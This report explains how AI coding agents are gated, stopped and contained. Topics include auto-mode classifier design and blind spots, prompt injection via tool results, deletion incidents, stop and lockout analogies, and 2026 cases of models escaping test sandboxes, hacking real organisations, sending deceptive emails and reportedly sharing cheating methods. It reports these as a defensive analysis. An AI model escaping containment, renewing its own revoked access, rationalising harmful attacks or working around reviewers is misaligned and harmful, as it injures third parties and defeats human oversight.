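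The biggest problem with applying the result to real work is that the testers had no stake in the code. They were not going to lose their own files or have to explain lost data to a customer. An engineer asked to approve a command that would delete her own company's database has more reason to be careful, and she also knows which database is the live one. The experiment therefore shows how badly people can do at this task, but it doesn't measure how often developers approve dangerous commands in their own projects.

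Anthropic sells the product that won the comparison, and it published the result while announcing that auto mode would become the default on several of its plans. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not produce safe behaviour, but points out that auto mode still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security results. The gap is large enough that the classifier probably does catch more dangerous commands than people do. Even if real developers caught three times as many as the testers, they would catch 41%, less than half the classifier's rate.

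Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Unlike the experiment's testers, these users were working on real projects. But they had also chosen their own mode, and some may have chosen manual approval because their work was riskier. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how common such harm is overall.

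### How the automatic reviewer works

Auto mode does not send every action to the classifier. Actions that only read or search go ahead, and so do edits to files inside the project. Narrow rules that the user has written still apply, but auto mode sets aside the very broad ones, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier, which works in two stages:

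1. A fast check answers only yes or no to whether the action should be blocked, under instructions to block if in doubt.
2. If the answer is yes, the same model goes over the same material again, this time reasoning step by step before it decides.

The fast check takes little enough compute to run on everything, but it blocks too many harmless actions to use alone. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, it would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. Adding the slower stage cut this to 0.4%, but also let through some dangerous actions that the fast check had caught. On a set of 52 real overeager actions, the share that got past the classifier rose from 6.6% with the fast check alone to 17% with both stages.

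The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes everything else, including the agent's own explanations, so that the classifier judges what the agent did and the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. An agent about to delete something might write that the user had implicitly approved the deletion, or that the files were certainly its own. Even if such a claim were an honest mistake, it would still sway a reader.

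It also removes the results of tool calls, such as the contents of files and web pages, because prompt injections arrive in them. Suppose a web page contains an instruction to send the user's passwords to a certain address. The classifier never receives the page, but it receives the agent's attempt to send the passwords, which the user never requested in their messages. A separate filter looks for planted instructions in tool results and adds a warning before the agent reads them.

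Without the agent's messages and the tool results, the classifier can't always check where the agent got its information. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the job's name in a list or made it up. But when Anthropic tried including this material, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. When given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested, because it no longer had their requests to compare against.

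When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach rather than work around the block. A false alarm therefore usually results in one extra attempt. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to a person.

### Vague consent

The 17% comes from 52 actions, about nine of which got through. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample is small because each case required Claude to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to record it.

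In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly counted a vague remark as permission. For example, a user says "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, and the agent overwrites the project's shared history. The classifier labels this as destructive but counts the remark as consent, even though the user said nothing about history. It can also wrongly count an earlier approval of something similar as consent. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions and found no version that fixed this without making the classifier worse overall.

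This weakness is much more serious when requests are deliberately ambiguous. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests to clear out items such as branches, jobs and stored files, with permitted and forbidden targets next to each other. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 unsafe actions the agent attempted, or 81%. The researchers stress that this figure is not comparable with Anthropic's 17%. Their requests were a stress test, whereas Anthropic collected mistakes from ordinary work. Ji and colleagues also tested a version from the spring, and Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a project contains unsaved work that a command would discard.

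Part of the 81% comes from actions the classifier never saw. More than a third of the agent's changes were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode doesn't check. When the usual command for cancelling a job was missing, the agent sometimes opened the file that listed the jobs and deleted the entry there. It was using the tool it had, not trying to evade the check. Exempting project files is reasonable for source code but makes little sense for files that control a running system, so an operator who keeps such files in the project folder should move them or protect them separately. Among the actions that did reach the classifier, it allowed 70% of the unsafe ones and blocked 32% of the safe ones.

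A classifier that reads only text has the same trouble that a person has with the rebuild command. Wu and colleagues ran auto mode, with a different model as the classifier, on the 102 tasks with secretly harmful tools, and harm occurred in 63% of them. A stricter reviewer didn't solve the problem. When they gave their own reviewing model the whole conversation but no information about effects, harm fell to 18%, but the model also blocked 62% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless.

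Their alternative, Caper, first runs each command in a disposable copy of the workspace with no network connection. It then gives the reviewing model a short report of what changed, and keeps or discards the result. In one task, a command to update a database also deleted three tables. The report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the model blocked the command. When Wu and colleagues replaced Claude Code's built-in classifier with Caper, using the same models, harm fell from 63% to 7%. On the broader set of tasks, where less of the harm was hidden, it fell from 14.8% to 10%.

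Caper can rehearse only what happens inside the copy. It can't rehearse sending an email, for example, because a sent email can't be taken back, so the actions that most need a careful decision are often the ones it can't try out. Hostile code might also run harmlessly during the rehearsal and do damage later, a case the tests did not cover.

### Ten thousand commands

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 commands over some months, and 20 of them are dangerous. The 20 is an invented number, but it makes the published rates easier to compare:

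| Reviewer | Dangerous commands that run | Harmless commands blocked |
|---|---|---|
| People, at the experiment's average | About 17 | Unknown |
| People after 50 or more prompts | 19 | Unknown |
| Classifier, at the experiment's rate | About 2 | About 40 |
| Classifier, at the 17% rate | 3 to 4 | About 40 |

Given the interval around the 17%, the figure in the last row could be anywhere from 2 to 6. If all 20 commands came from requests as ambiguous as those Ji and colleagues wrote, about 16 would run, which is hardly better than the testers managed. The classifier's advantage therefore depends on how clearly people say what they want.

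People would also have to answer all 10,000 prompts. At five seconds each, that takes nearly 14 hours, and only one prompt in 500 concerns anything dangerous. The classifier blocks fewer than 60 commands, of which about 17 are dangerous. If a person reviewed only the blocked commands, nearly a third would deserve a refusal, so the reviewer would have much more reason to pay attention. This review would not catch the dangerous commands the classifier had let through.

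### Workers who defeat machine guards

Factories had this problem long before software did. *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, a German study by Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), is the source of the best-known estimate, that workers have defeated about 37% of protective devices. To defeat a device is to disable it on purpose, for example by removing a guard or bridging its switch. The researchers surveyed about 1,000 safety experts and investigated about 200 machines in detail. The 37% is not a count, because the questionnaire, which DGUV still publishes, asked the experts what percentage of devices they believed were out of action permanently or temporarily.

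The psychologist Kai Lüken, who headed the project, said in DGUV's press release on the study that most of the affected machines were recent and carried the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets European requirements. Old machinery was therefore not to blame, and in some cases the supplier had even explained how to defeat the device and provided the tools.

A later survey, DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, gives a clearer idea of the motive. Its 839 respondents, mostly safety professionals, answered between 2020 and 2022 and estimated that guards were out of action at least some of the time on 27% of machines. The usual reason was that a guard slowed a task down or made it impossible. Asked which tasks were the worst, 63% named finding and clearing faults, and about half named setting up and repairing the machine. A worker doing these jobs often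 has to watch the moving parts closely, which a closed guard prevents. The two surveys had different respondents and different questions, so the drop from 37% to 27% doesn't prove that things have improved, though most of the respondents believed they had.

A developer who starts a Claude Code session with prompts switched off, or lets it run every Python program so as not to be asked again, is doing much the same as the machine operator who bypasses the guard, and for the same reason. The software case is worse in one respect, because the operator usually puts his own hand at risk, whereas the developer may be risking other people's data.

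*Playing Dangerously with Fire* (Hofmann, 2022) attributes most of these cases to faults in the machine's protective design, which make workers see the guard as harassment, rather than to recklessness. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) argues that designers should remove the incentive to bypass guards, since many machines have no safe way of setting up or finding faults. A special mode for these tasks might let the machine move slowly while the guard is open. A sandbox that lets an agent work without prompts serves a similar purpose, as does auto mode, because the user no longer gains much by switching the protection off. Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, told Anthropic that fatigue had been pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely.

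Managers' attitudes also matter. Half of the respondents to the later survey knew of a case in which a superior had been aware of a defeated guard. In companies where managers tolerated defeated guards, an estimated 33% of machines had them, compared with 23% elsewhere. These figures can't show whether the tolerance or the defeated guards came first, but a firm that writes rules about agents and then praises whoever finishes fastest is probably making the same mistake as those managers. Administrators can at least set Claude Code's starting mode for the whole organisation.

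### Keeping people in charge of high-stakes changes

Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions when the stakes are high, as with changes to live infrastructure. It wrote earlier that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who approves each action carefully. But in one experiment, people caught only one dangerous command in seven. The advice makes sense only if people catch more when they carefully review a few important actions than when they click through hundreds of routine ones.

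There are good reasons to require a person's approval before an agent takes an action such as deleting live data. The classifier's main error is about what the user consented to, and the user can settle that by answering a question. Someone who knows the system may also know things that no transcript contains, such as that a database labelled "test" has been serving a customer since last week. Asking is also a small burden compared with the possible loss. A few prompts a month before deleting live data take almost no time, whereas a thousand about harmless edits waste an afternoon and teach people to stop reading them.

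The evidence that people would review rare requests carefully is weaker. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people pay attention when a decision is rare and they understand it. But the testers missed most dangerous commands even before they had time to tire. An experiment in which engineers review rare changes to systems they are responsible for would settle the question, but nobody seems to have run one.

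An operator can make approval prompts easier to answer well. A prompt to delete storage could give the volume's name, when a program last used it and whether a backup exists elsewhere. Caper's reports show that effects are much more useful to see than commands, and a person could read those reports as easily as a model could. The prompt should also go to someone who knows enough to answer it. Whoever started the agent is a convenient choice but may know nothing about the database involved. *PegasusAI Studio* keeps an approval prompt for submitting a computing workflow, even when the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

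Approval is still not a good main defence. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, uses the Claude Code figures to argue that companies should build fixed limits into their infrastructure and add classifiers on top. Anthropic likewise describes its classifier as one layer inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one. It also opposes rules that would make people approve every action, arguing that they would cause friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in avoiding such rules, but its argument is sound for routine commands. It is not an argument against requiring a person's approval for the few actions that could ruin someone else's business.

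For some actions, a clear request from the user may not be enough. Auto mode now has a category of hard denials, which includes sending code or secrets outside the company. The classifier is designed never to approve these actions, whatever the user says, and organisations can add their own denials. A user who still wants to go ahead has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

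## Stopping an agent and undoing its damage

If people can easily undo an action, they have less need to approve it first. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 file edits a month, five of them wrong, and a person takes ten minutes to undo each bad one. The repairs take 50 minutes. Approving all 1,000 edits at five seconds each would take 83 minutes, and the approver would probably still miss some of the five. Approval is easier to justify for deletions that nobody can reverse, because a single bad one can be a bigger loss than the time spent answering a year of prompts.

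This reasoning assumes that somebody notices the mistake in time. A wrong figure in a spreadsheet can go unnoticed for months while people copy it into other documents and the last backup with the right figure expires. Operators who stop approving actions in advance therefore need to use some of the time they save to check results.

### Ways to make an action reversible

Version control software such as Git records versions of a project's files, so a user can compare them and restore an old one. It can restore only what someone has recorded. Git normally keeps the history in a hidden folder inside the project, so an agent that can delete the project can delete the history too.

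A snapshot captures a whole disk or database at one moment, including files not under version control. Restoring it discards any good work done since, so the best time to take one is just before a risky job. Snapshots often depend on the same storage as the original and can disappear with it, as PocketOS's attached backups did.

With delayed deletion, the system hides the data at once but erases it only after a set period, such as 48 hours. This works if the agent can't shorten the period or erase the hidden data before it ends. It doesn't help if the agent overwrites a file with meaningless data instead of deleting it.

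Many tools can also preview a change by listing what a command would do without running it. The number of items affected is often the most useful part. A preview of Malhotra's cluster clean-up would have listed about 200 jobs, far more than a routine clean-up should touch. A preview only helps if it selects items the same way as the real run, and if either a person checks it or a fixed rule blocks the command when the count is too high.

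The last resort is a backup that the operator keeps under a separate account, where the agent may be able to add new copies but can't delete or overwrite old ones. Restoring a nightly backup can still lose a day's work, and nobody knows whether the backup is usable until someone has practised restoring it.

An agent shouldn't be in charge of undoing its own mistakes. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that, while trying to reverse an error, mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it. Testing the safeguards can be dangerous too, as Tom's Hardware reports in *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, so such tests should run on a machine that holds nothing of value.

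### What nobody can take back

These methods restore the operator's own data but can't retrieve what has already gone to somebody else. A company can make a leaked password useless by replacing it, but it can't do the same for a customer's medical history. A second email can correct the first, though the recipient may already have acted on the original. Recovering a completed payment takes a new transaction and often the recipient's consent.

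Operators can sometimes delay an agent's actions to leave time to cancel them. If outgoing emails wait in a queue for ten minutes, a person or a fixed rule can remove a bad one before it is sent. Payments can wait for a daily batch. The delay is useless if the queue goes unchecked. Some messages are too urgent to wait, so they still need approval beforehand and strict limits.

### Three ways to stop

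IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. The software counterparts in the table are an analogy and not part of the standard.

| Category | On a machine | For an agent | Main drawback for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut power to the moving parts at once | Kill the process | Work may stop halfway |
| 1 | Stop under control, then cut the power | Finish or roll back the current step, then revoke the credentials | The agent keeps its access until the step is over |
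| 2 | Stop under control and leave the power on | Pause the loop, keeping its history and credentials | The credentials still work |

The standard requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or 1, so a stop that leaves the power on doesn't qualify. By the same reasoning, a pause button is useful when an agent has misunderstood its task but isn't enough when the agent is doing serious damage.

A heavy saw blade can keep spinning after its motor loses power, so a powered brake may stop it sooner than cutting the power would. Similarly, after an operator kills an agent's process, jobs that the agent started on other computers keep running, and a cloud provider will still carry out a request it has already accepted. The operator also has to cancel those jobs and revoke the agent's credentials.

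In a category 1 stop, if the operator revokes the agent's credentials before rolling back its changes, the rollback may fail because it usually requires access to the systems that hold those changes. But if an attacker controls the agent, every extra second of access is dangerous, so the operator should revoke the credentials first and repair the damage later with a different account.

### Half-finished work

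Suppose an agent handles a refund by marking the order as refunded and then sending the money. If someone kills the process between the two steps, the shop's records show a refund that the customer never received. If the agent sends the money first, the same interruption leaves the order not marked as refunded, so the agent may send the money again when it restarts.

Database transactions solve part of this problem. A transaction is a group of changes that either all take effect or all fail, so killing a process partway through one leaves no partial change in the database. But the shop's database and the payment company's systems don't normally share a transaction, so the refund can still end up half done.

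A program can also stop halfway because of its own errors. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to prevent this for agents that act by writing code. The model writes each action as a piece of Scala code. A compiler, the software that translates code into a runnable program, checks the entire piece before any of it runs. If the check fails, nothing runs, and the model receives the error messages and tries again.

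In one example, an agent has to subtract 50 from a balance of 100 and return the new balance as a whole number. The model writes one line that subtracts 50 and another that returns a sentence containing the balance. A sentence isn't a number, so the compiler rejects both lines and the balance stays at 100. A system that found the error only when it reached the second line would already have subtracted 50. If the agent then tried again from the start, it could subtract another 50.

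Such errors are common. The compiler rejected 8.6% of the code that the model DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote for a set of hard research questions, and 22.4% of the code it wrote in simulated conversations with retail customers. The check seems to make the agent less capable, though. Across 392 customer-service tasks, the same model solved 76.0% with LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. Zhao and colleagues describe the two as "on par", which understates the gap. They expect the results to improve if developers train models to write this kind of code.

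The compiler also can't follow code that launches an outside program, so Zhao and colleagues recommend a setting that forbids it. Even then, the guarantee covers only code that the compiler rejects. An operator can still kill an accepted program halfway through. A program that runs to the end can still do the wrong thing or, as Zhao and colleagues write, "Well-typed is not correct." LACUNA therefore removes one cause of half-finished work, but an emergency stop still needs transactions and backups.

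### Locking an agent out during maintenance

An engineer repairing a database that an agent normally manages needs to keep the agent out until the repair is over. Factories use lockout/tagout to keep machines off during repairs. Telling the agent to leave the database alone is only a warning tag, like the code freeze that failed at Replit. Pausing the agent leaves its credential working, so it is closer to pressing a push button, which OSHA doesn't accept for lockout. Disabling the credential at the database is much more like a lock, because the database rejects the agent's requests whatever the agent's prompt contains.

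The rest of the lockout procedure applies fairly well to agents. Just as a stopped machine can still hold energy in a raised weight or a compressed spring, a stopped agent can leave behind queued jobs, scheduled tasks and open connections. The engineer has to clear these, then send a harmless request with the agent's credential to confirm that the database rejects it. The agent must also be unable to restore its own access. Microsoft's cloud agent, which arranged a new GitHub login when its token expired, would have undone this lockout.

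An agent's credentials are harder to trace than a machine's power supplies. An electrician can follow the cables into a press, but a second token with the same permissions may be stored in a file everyone has forgotten.

### Deleting 48,000 files in 103 seconds

Some people give an agent broad access and plan to watch it, ready to press stop. An incident in September 2026 is a good test of that plan. Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, describes a developer who asked Claude Code to refresh a copy of a project on a Windows computer. The existing script couldn't update the copy in place, so the agent wrote a new script that would delete the old copy.

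The copy contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but lead to folders elsewhere on the disk, in this case to the live project. The agent's script followed them and deleted the files it found there. Its log recorded 55,550 deletions, of which the developer attributes 7,332 to the old copy and 48,218 to the live project.

According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer had told the agent not to change the working files, and ten earlier jobs in the same series had gone well. The script also damaged the project's Git history. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had the files' contents, and the developer had no up-to-date copy on another server.

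The whole story comes from the developer's since-deleted Reddit post, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. Nobody has independently confirmed the number of files. But the mechanism is plausible, and the arithmetic would be much the same for any fast script.

The script deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, or about 466 a second. If the losses came at a steady rate, someone who stopped it after 20 seconds would already have lost about 9,300 live files. Noticing the problem would probably have taken longer than that, because replacing an old copy normally involves deleting thousands of files, so the deletions would have looked right at first. After ten successful jobs, few people would have been watching closely. The agent told the developer "I broke something" only after the script had finished.

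### Automatic limits

A person can't react fast enough to a script like this, so software has to limit how many files the agent can delete and how quickly. These limits are hard to choose. The old copy contained 7,332 files, so a cap of 8,000 deletions would have allowed the agent to delete it as intended. But the script would have reached that cap in about 15 seconds, after deleting at least 668 live files and possibly thousands, depending on the order in which it worked.

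A speed limit would have given the developer more time to react. At 100 deletions a minute, someone who reacted after 20 seconds would have lost at most about 33 files, but clearing the old copy would have taken 73 minutes instead of a few seconds. An operator could shorten this delay by letting the job run at full speed once a person has approved a preview. Here, the preview would have listed 55,550 files instead of the roughly 7,300 the developer expected.

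A rule about location would have worked better than either number. If the operating system had blocked the deletion of files whose real location was outside the old copy, the script couldn't have deleted anything in the live project. Claude Code's built-in sandbox can restrict where commands write, but as Antipov points out, it doesn't work on Windows without WSL2, a way of running Linux inside Windows.

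All these limits have to apply to individual files, not to the agent's tool calls. One tool call can start a script that deletes tens of thousands of files, so a counter in the harness might record only one action.

Claude Code's auto mode stops an agent automatically after three of its actions in a row, or 20 in a session, have been refused. The decision then normally returns to the user, but in an unattended run the harness ends the process. Anthropic describes this as a backstop against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want.

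A well-behaved agent should rarely trigger the rule. At the classifier's measured false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would make about 5,000 harmless tool calls on average before reaching 20 false alarms, although false alarms may cluster when an agent retries similar actions. The rule doesn't protect against a destructive script that the classifier allows, because the script can delete any number of files without adding to the count of refusals.

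Ewing (2026), in *Does Your AI Agent Need a Kill Switch?*, proposes a limit based on damage. Software would compare the state of the system before and after each action, and automatically roll the action back if the change exceeded a threshold. In the Windows case, this comparison would have come only after the script had finished, but the rollback could still have restored the project if a snapshot had been stored out of the script's reach. It couldn't have retrieved a sent email or a payment. Ewing, who is building a product of this kind, also wants people to judge agent systems by how fast they can stop a rogue agent. At 466 files a second, though, hundreds of files would be lost even if the agent were stopped after one second, so the ability to restore files matters at least as much as speed.

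### Microsoft's draft rules on shutdown

The stops described so far act on the agent from outside, but a developer can also try to train a model to accept being stopped. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, released as a draft in September 2026, bars Microsoft's own models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning, according to *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026). *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that the draft also requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

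Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. The 37-page document is meant to guide model development in 2027 and beyond (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*).

The rule about failing a task would apply to cases like the cloud agent's expired GitHub token. A model that reliably followed the draft would have reported that it couldn't finish, even if nobody had thought to forbid a new login. This is an advantage over an outside control, which can block only the routes its designers covered.

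But the rule protects people only when the model follows it. Shutting down the agent's virtual machine or revoking its credentials works regardless of what text the model produces. An operator can tell which kind of stop a product has by asking whether it would still work if the model did everything it could to keep running. A button that sends the model a request to stop would fail this test because the model could ignore it. A button that ends the process would pass, provided the agent can't alter the button's software or start another copy of itself elsewhere.

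Auto mode uses both approaches. It instructs the model not to work around a refusal, which depends on the model following the instruction. It also stops the agent when refusals reach a limit, even if the agent has ignored every instruction.

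## Testing and monitoring the containment

An agent's settings can list a barrier that isn't working, as can happen with Claude Code's sandbox. The user might not notice, because most tasks never come near the limits. To find out, testers have to try to get past the barrier on the same computer that the agent will use, with the same account, tools and settings, because a barrier that works on a developer's clean laptop may fail on a server that somebody else set up.

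In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that machines it had been using for security tests were connected to the internet. It had believed they were offline, and the prompts told its models so. Trying to load a web page from inside the machines before the tests would probably have exposed the mistake.

### A short acceptance test

An acceptance test is a check that equipment must pass before anyone relies on it. For an agent's containment, a short one consists of three attempts that should all fail:

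| Attempt | How to make it safely | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Write outside the permitted folders | Create an empty file, and never delete or change a real one | No file appears, and the log records the attempt |
| Connect to an address that isn't on the allowlist | Use a server that the operator controls | Nothing reaches the server, and the log records the address |
| Read a dummy credential | Plant a fake key where a real one might be, such as the home directory | The read fails, and the log records it |

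A script should make these attempts from inside the sandbox. If the tester asks the agent to make them and the model declines, the result reflects the model's training and leaves the barrier untested. The tester should also repeat the attempts through every tool the agent has, since a sandbox may cover only some of them. Links between folders, which led the Windows script into the live project, need a separate check. Anthropic advises finding out where a link leads before deciding whether to allow the write.

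Tests of the containment should also check that permitted actions succeed, such as writing to the agent's own project folder or reaching an address on the allowlist. If these fail, the forbidden attempts may be failing only because the whole set-up is broken.

Codex and Cursor would probably fail the dummy-credential check with their default settings. If they do, the operator can restrict which files the agent can read or move the real credentials somewhere it can't read.

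Logging a blocked connection matters as much as blocking it. One is usually a harmless accident, but 50 in an hour suggest that the agent, or someone controlling it, is looking for a way out of the sandbox.

Operators should repeat the test after every change of model, tool or configuration. A new model may try routes that the old one did not, a new tool may bring its own network access, and a changed setting can disable several protections at once. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an internal setting that stopped a filter from blocking or logging dangerous requests. The roughly 50,000 people with access under that setting were chatting with a model, not running agents, but a test that checked for both a refusal and a log entry would have caught the fault.

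### Intrusions during tests in 2026

A sandbox can pass all three checks and still let an agent out. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an "even more capable" model, according to *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), they were trying to steal the answers to the test they were taking and carried out tens of thousands of automated actions.

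Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, five days before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. Ingram writes in *Should we be worried about the Hugging Face hack?* that the models had been on the internet for a significant time before anyone knew. The environment presumably blocked ordinary connections, since the models needed the flaw to reach the internet, so a simple connection test would have found nothing wrong.

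OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Across six of them, models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, built by an outside company called Irregular, in which they had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden data. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular led to a misconfiguration that left internet access open.

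The three models involved did different things:

- Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target. It got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later added that it had deleted records.
- Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems.
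- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic could at first reach only two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic hadn't noticed either, partly because it generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts. With six such runs among 141,006, a random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4% chance of including any of them.

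The July search missed a batch of transcripts. Anthropic found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The batch included a fourth intrusion, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the January model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but could not because of a flaw in the set-up. It then broke into someone else's system and stopped only when its computing budget ran out. An acceptance test should therefore also confirm that the agent can end a task and report failure.

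The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had similar trouble even though nothing was misconfigured. Its *Incident Report* explains that AISI deliberately gives models access to the open internet and disables some safety filters to find out what they can do. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

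Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* reports that the agents created fake identities on GitHub, sent deceptive emails and tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no real-world harm, according to the technical report that Willison quotes. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July. Cyber Daily reports that an investigation began within an hour of the discovery.

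An environment that seems safe with one model may not be safe with another. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 acted beyond the intended scope in nine of its 43 runs, compared with one of the 79 runs with other models.

### What the tests mean for deployed agents

In these cyber tests, the models had instructions to break into something, and the filters that normally stop a released model from hacking were deliberately turned off. Nine runs in 43 is therefore not a failure rate for office assistants. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. It found that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked Anthropic's first three incidents, and that the reviewers in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of them.

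However, some organisations use models without those filters. Anthropic gives selected partners access to Mythos 5 with no cyber safeguards, and at the end of August it was still preparing containment rules for those partners. Filters against hacking also do little to prevent accidents that involve no hacking, such as an agent with a valid token deleting the wrong database.

OODA Loop's *What Happened* disputes that cyber tests account for everything that went wrong at OpenAI. It alleges that OpenAI models created a message board during training, outside any cyber test, and used it to share ways to hack and cheat.

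After Anthropic's July disclosure, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote in advice to organisations deploying agents that two reports in nine days did not establish an industry pattern but did show that the risk was no longer hypothetical. That is a fair reading, but the more practical lesson for these organisations is that Anthropic's mistake was ordinary. Two companies each misunderstood how the other had set up the network, which could happen to any business that rents its agent from one supplier and its servers from another.

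### The dispute over causes

Anthropic's explanation changed over the summer. In July, the company called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The prompt had told the models that they were in a simulation, and they had stuck to the task they were given. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models had stopped without being told to.

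By 31 August, Anthropic was blaming the models as well as its own security, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Its longer assessment of 9 September describes two faults in the models. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The other is recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

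Researchers gathered part of the evidence by restarting the models at points in the original runs and changing what they saw. When Mythos 5 was given clearer signs that it was not in a simulation, it was more likely to mention possible harm but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the signs were unambiguous. Researchers also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of individual tool calls without the preceding history, and these copies were much more likely to recognise a real system.

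The same method cast doubt on the reassuring result from July. The research model that had originally stopped carried on attacking in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by chance. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It did better than expected when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, attacking much less often.

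Anthropic now accepts that it should not have made such strong claims about what its models believed based only on what they wrote. AISI's researchers reached a similar view of Mythos 5 from their own incident. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less prominent results in models from other companies.

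In Anthropic's simulated version of one such exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how worrying the 30% is. In its replication of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* still sees the supply chain for evaluations as the main problem, because one partner, Irregular, built the environments in all four Anthropic incidents. OpenAI has disclosed a separate case, also involving Irregular, in which its models broke into a real website after they were given internet access by mistake.

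The two explanations are compatible, because each of these intrusions needed both an open connection and a model that would misuse it. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. It makes sense for an operator to start by closing connections, since that can be done in an afternoon and the operator can't retrain the model. But closing the obvious connection wasn't enough at OpenAI, where the models found a flaw in the sandbox. When a barrier has an unknown weakness, containment depends largely on whether the model searches for it.

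### What the laboratories changed

Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Before resuming, it added a classifier that detects attempts to escape or unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks any such action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal cyber tests to stronger isolation.

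It built a similar classifier for training, with changes to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. A review of recent internal evaluations found no case in which a model had broken through the sandbox to reach outside systems, but found several misconfigurations that models had used.

Outside organisations that test Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards now have to follow a set of rules, which go well beyond the short acceptance test:

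- Tests run without internet access by default, and the tester verifies the configuration before every evaluation.
- The model itself first looks for weaknesses in the sandbox and tries to escape, under close human supervision and with no internet connection. If it succeeds, it must stop and report.
- The tester confirms that the exercise has a solution, because agents faced with an impossible task often look for other ways to complete it.
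- The prompt states which targets and actions are in scope.
- A monitor that knows the scope watches the run, ends it if the model goes outside that scope, and alerts a person.

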